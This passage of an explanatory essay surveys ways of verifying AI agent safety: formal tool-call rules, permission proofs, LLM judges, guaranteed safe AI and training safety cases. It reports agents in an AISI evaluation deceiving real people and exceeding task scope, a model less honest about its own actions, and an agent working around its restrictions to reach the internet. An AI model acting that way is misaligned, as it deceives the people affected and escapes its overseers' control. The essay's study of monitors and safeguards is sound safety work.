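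Even a perfect interval would describe only this evaluation. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as it normally did when measuring a model's maximum capabilities. It hadn't told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its scope, but agents also misbehaved in runs with the necessary instructions. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere and isn't certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

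The rate doesn't carry over to an office assistant with its filters on, but the runs do disprove the claim that models with alignment training never deceive real people unless told to. One counterexample is enough to disprove that claim, but showing that such deception is rare takes far more runs. If AISI repaired its evaluation and all 122 new runs were independent and free of violations, the zero-failure bound would put the violation rate below 2.4% at 95% confidence.

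### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained the decision in a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted by thezvi. The model was less honest with users than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about which actions it had taken. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", going ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

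A developer can evidently act on a rule about scope without formally defining scope, because comparing two models requires only a fixed set of tests and a consistent way of judging the results. Such a comparison can show that a new model is worse than the old one, but not that the old one was safe.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a research model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September through a gap in the network controls, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI treats this incident as a separate case.

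### Rules on tool calls

Parts of the problem do allow exact rules. A tool call has fixed fields, such as the address of a web request or the recipient of a message, and a small program can check them before anything happens. If $L$ is a list of approved addresses, one such rule is

$$\mathsf{G}\,(\textit{request}\rightarrow \textit{address}\in L).$$

Rules can also depend on the past. The rule "After reading a private file, never send anything outside" is written $\mathsf{G}(\textit{read}\rightarrow\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{send})$. It has the same form as the button rule and needs the same three-state automaton. The checking program is a shield without lookahead, and it works only if every action goes through it.

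Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) built a language for writing safety rules for agents in *AgentSpec*. Each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and a response, such as blocking the action or asking the user. They report that their rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code, with delays of milliseconds. The remaining cases show that a rule can be enforced exactly and still not cover every unsafe action.

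AISI's evaluation shows how large that gap can be. The evaluation allowed internet access so that agents could download tools for the task, and some agents used it to act against people. A rule that permits a website permits everything the agent can do there unless someone adds rules about content, and a message has no field that records whether it is deceptive.

### What permissions can prove

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) examines what enforced permissions guarantee when an agent improves. Its test case is a program with eight yes-or-no inputs, which feed a tree of seven gates. Each gate combines two values by AND, OR or XOR (true if exactly one of the two is true). All gates start as AND, and an agent may change only the gates it has permission to change. The agent must make the program match a target, and a verifier checks the result on all 256 input combinations.

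An agent that may change only the four gates directly above the inputs cannot solve the task if the target is "the first four inputs are all true, or the last four are", however it is trained. When the first four inputs are true and the last four are false, the correct output is true. But every gate in the second half receives only false values, and AND, OR and XOR all turn two false values into false. The top gate is still AND, so the program outputs false.

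An agent permitted to change all seven gates can reach 2,187 targets. An agent that tried candidates in order needed an average of 1,094 calls to the verifier, while one that stored the verifier's counterexamples and skipped the candidates they ruled out needed 10.4. Both could reach the same targets. An agent permitted to change only the four lower gates can reach 81 targets.

Lu generalises this into a condition on upgrades. The verifier checks a solution together with a record of how the agent reached it. The condition holds if the new verifier accepts only solutions that the old one would have accepted with the same record, and if the old system permitted all of the new system's default records. In that case, every task the new system solves by default was already solvable under the old permissions. To prove that an upgrade can do something new, one must therefore identify a change in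 what the verifier accepts or in which records the system permits.

An operator who has proved that an agent's permissions exclude a harmful act doesn't have to repeat the proof for each new model. But if the permissions allow the act and earlier models were merely too weak to find it, a model that searches better can find it. AISI describes a similar case, in which it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as they improved. OpenAI's agent spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions, where earlier models had given up.

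Lu's agents are hand-written search programs, not neural networks. The exact check takes twice as long with each added input, and for 30 inputs it would have to cover more than a billion cases.

### Judges and sampled conversations

Where no program can check a rule, developers often ask another language model to judge the transcript. Lu's paper includes a theorem about repeating an unreliable check. Suppose each check accepts a correct solution with probability at least 2/3 and a wrong one with probability at most 1/3. A majority of $N$ independent checks then errs with probability at most

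$$e^{-N/18},$$

so 83 checks bring the error below 1%. If a judge misreads a certain kind of deception in the same way every time, however, 83 votes contain no more information than one. Lu stresses that agreement among learned judges doesn't prove them right, because it establishes neither independence nor the 2/3 and 1/3 limits.

Given a trusted judge, the same statistics apply to conversations as to robots. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) represent a conversation as a path through a graph that links questions of similar meaning. They sample paths at random, or adapt them to the model's refusals, and compute a confidence interval for the probability of a catastrophic answer. For the worst model, the lower end of this interval reached 70%. This bound certifies that the risk is at least that high, but like the statistical certificates for robots,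 it holds only for the distribution that the testers chose.

Runs of agents with tools are harder to sample than conversations. A tester can start each conversation fresh, but accounts and messages that an agent leaves on the internet remain there for the next run. Testing long tasks is also slow. Showing that fewer than 1% of week-long runs contain a violation takes 299 runs without one, or almost six years if done one after another. Running them in parallel saves time but gives the agents more opportunities to influence one another.

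### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a more ambitious programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world,
- a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable,
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

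Skalse and Abate, who studied the limits of Markov rewards, contributed to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, as did Clark Barrett, a co-author of *Reluplex*. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up the idea in its Safeguarded AI programme, whose first director was Dalrymple.

The verifier can avoid part of the exponential growth by checking the AI's proposed plan instead of the network that produced it. The AI can also write the proof, since checking a finished proof is usually much easier than finding one. Critics object that this leaves the two hardest components unsolved. A proof about a world model doesn't cover whatever the model omits, and nobody knows how to write "harm" or "deception" as a formula.

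The proponents reply that neither the world model nor the specification has to be complete. The world model can be approximate if it represents uncertainty accurately, for example by allowing a range of outcomes instead of predicting one. The specification can rule out one kind of harm in one application without capturing all human values.

This reply is convincing for a power grid, where engineers have equations and can agree on what an overload is, but much weaker for an agent on the open internet. In the AISI case, the outcome depended on whether a stranger would approve a piece of code. A cautious world model would have to allow for both decisions, so the proof would succeed only if the agent never submitted dangerous code. The verifier would therefore have to recognise such code or block all code submissions. The same difficulty arose with the robot among people.

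### Safety cases for training

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. This approach does not rely on a complete formal specification. The document calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It covers only training, not the use of the finished model.

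The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a safety argument that rests on several layers of protection rather than on a proof of one property of the policy. Reviewers clean the training data, and graders penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, so that training doesn't reward misbehaviour. Automated graders don't see the model's written reasoning, because a model that earns reward for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions. If the agent misbehaves anyway, sandboxes should keep it from reaching outside systems, and live monitoring should alert a person and pause the run.

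These claims differ in how precisely anyone can state them. "No connection leads from the training cluster to the internet" is close to a formal specification, and engineers can test it without defining misbehaviour. "The monitor catches misaligned actions" depends on judges and labelled examples. Several senior managers settle what remains by reviewing the safety case, and each can veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

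The strength of such an argument depends on whether the layers fail independently. If each of three layers misses one dangerous attempt in 20, one attempt in 8,000 gets through when the misses are independent, but one in 20 gets through when the same attempts defeat all three. There is reason to expect some dependence, because a more capable agent is better at both escaping a sandbox and evading a monitor. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found monitoring becomes harder as capabilities grow.

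Published evidence for the monitoring layer is still limited. After the problems with its long-running agent, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the agent had misbehaved, this time with a monitor that follows the whole trajectory. The monitor caught considerably more misaligned actions than the earlier safeguards, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. But these were known failures, which the agent didn't necessarily repeat in the replay, and a new kind of failure is a harder test of the monitor.

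OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Training now takes place without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out of the training environment. If they fail to find a way out, that would not prove that none exists.

Outside assessors will examine part of the argument. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recounts, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months on four claims about *subversion*, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers:

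1. Training did not create an incentive for it.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The third claim is the easiest to check because it concerns a finite record, but a clean record means little if the fourth claim is false. If all four claims are true, they make it less plausible that a model will subvert its developers in a new situation, as a safety case is supposed to do, but they don't logically rule it out. Thezvi calls OpenAI's September guidelines a good list but doubts that carrying out all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

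By 1 December, OpenAI was also proposing shared capability thresholds for the industry. Before a model crossed one, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. For the first threshold, the test would focus on how well people can monitor the model. InfoCom reports that the main metric would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. A numerical threshold is easier to state precisely than a rule about scope. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, so two models on the same side of the threshold could differ greatly in what they can do.
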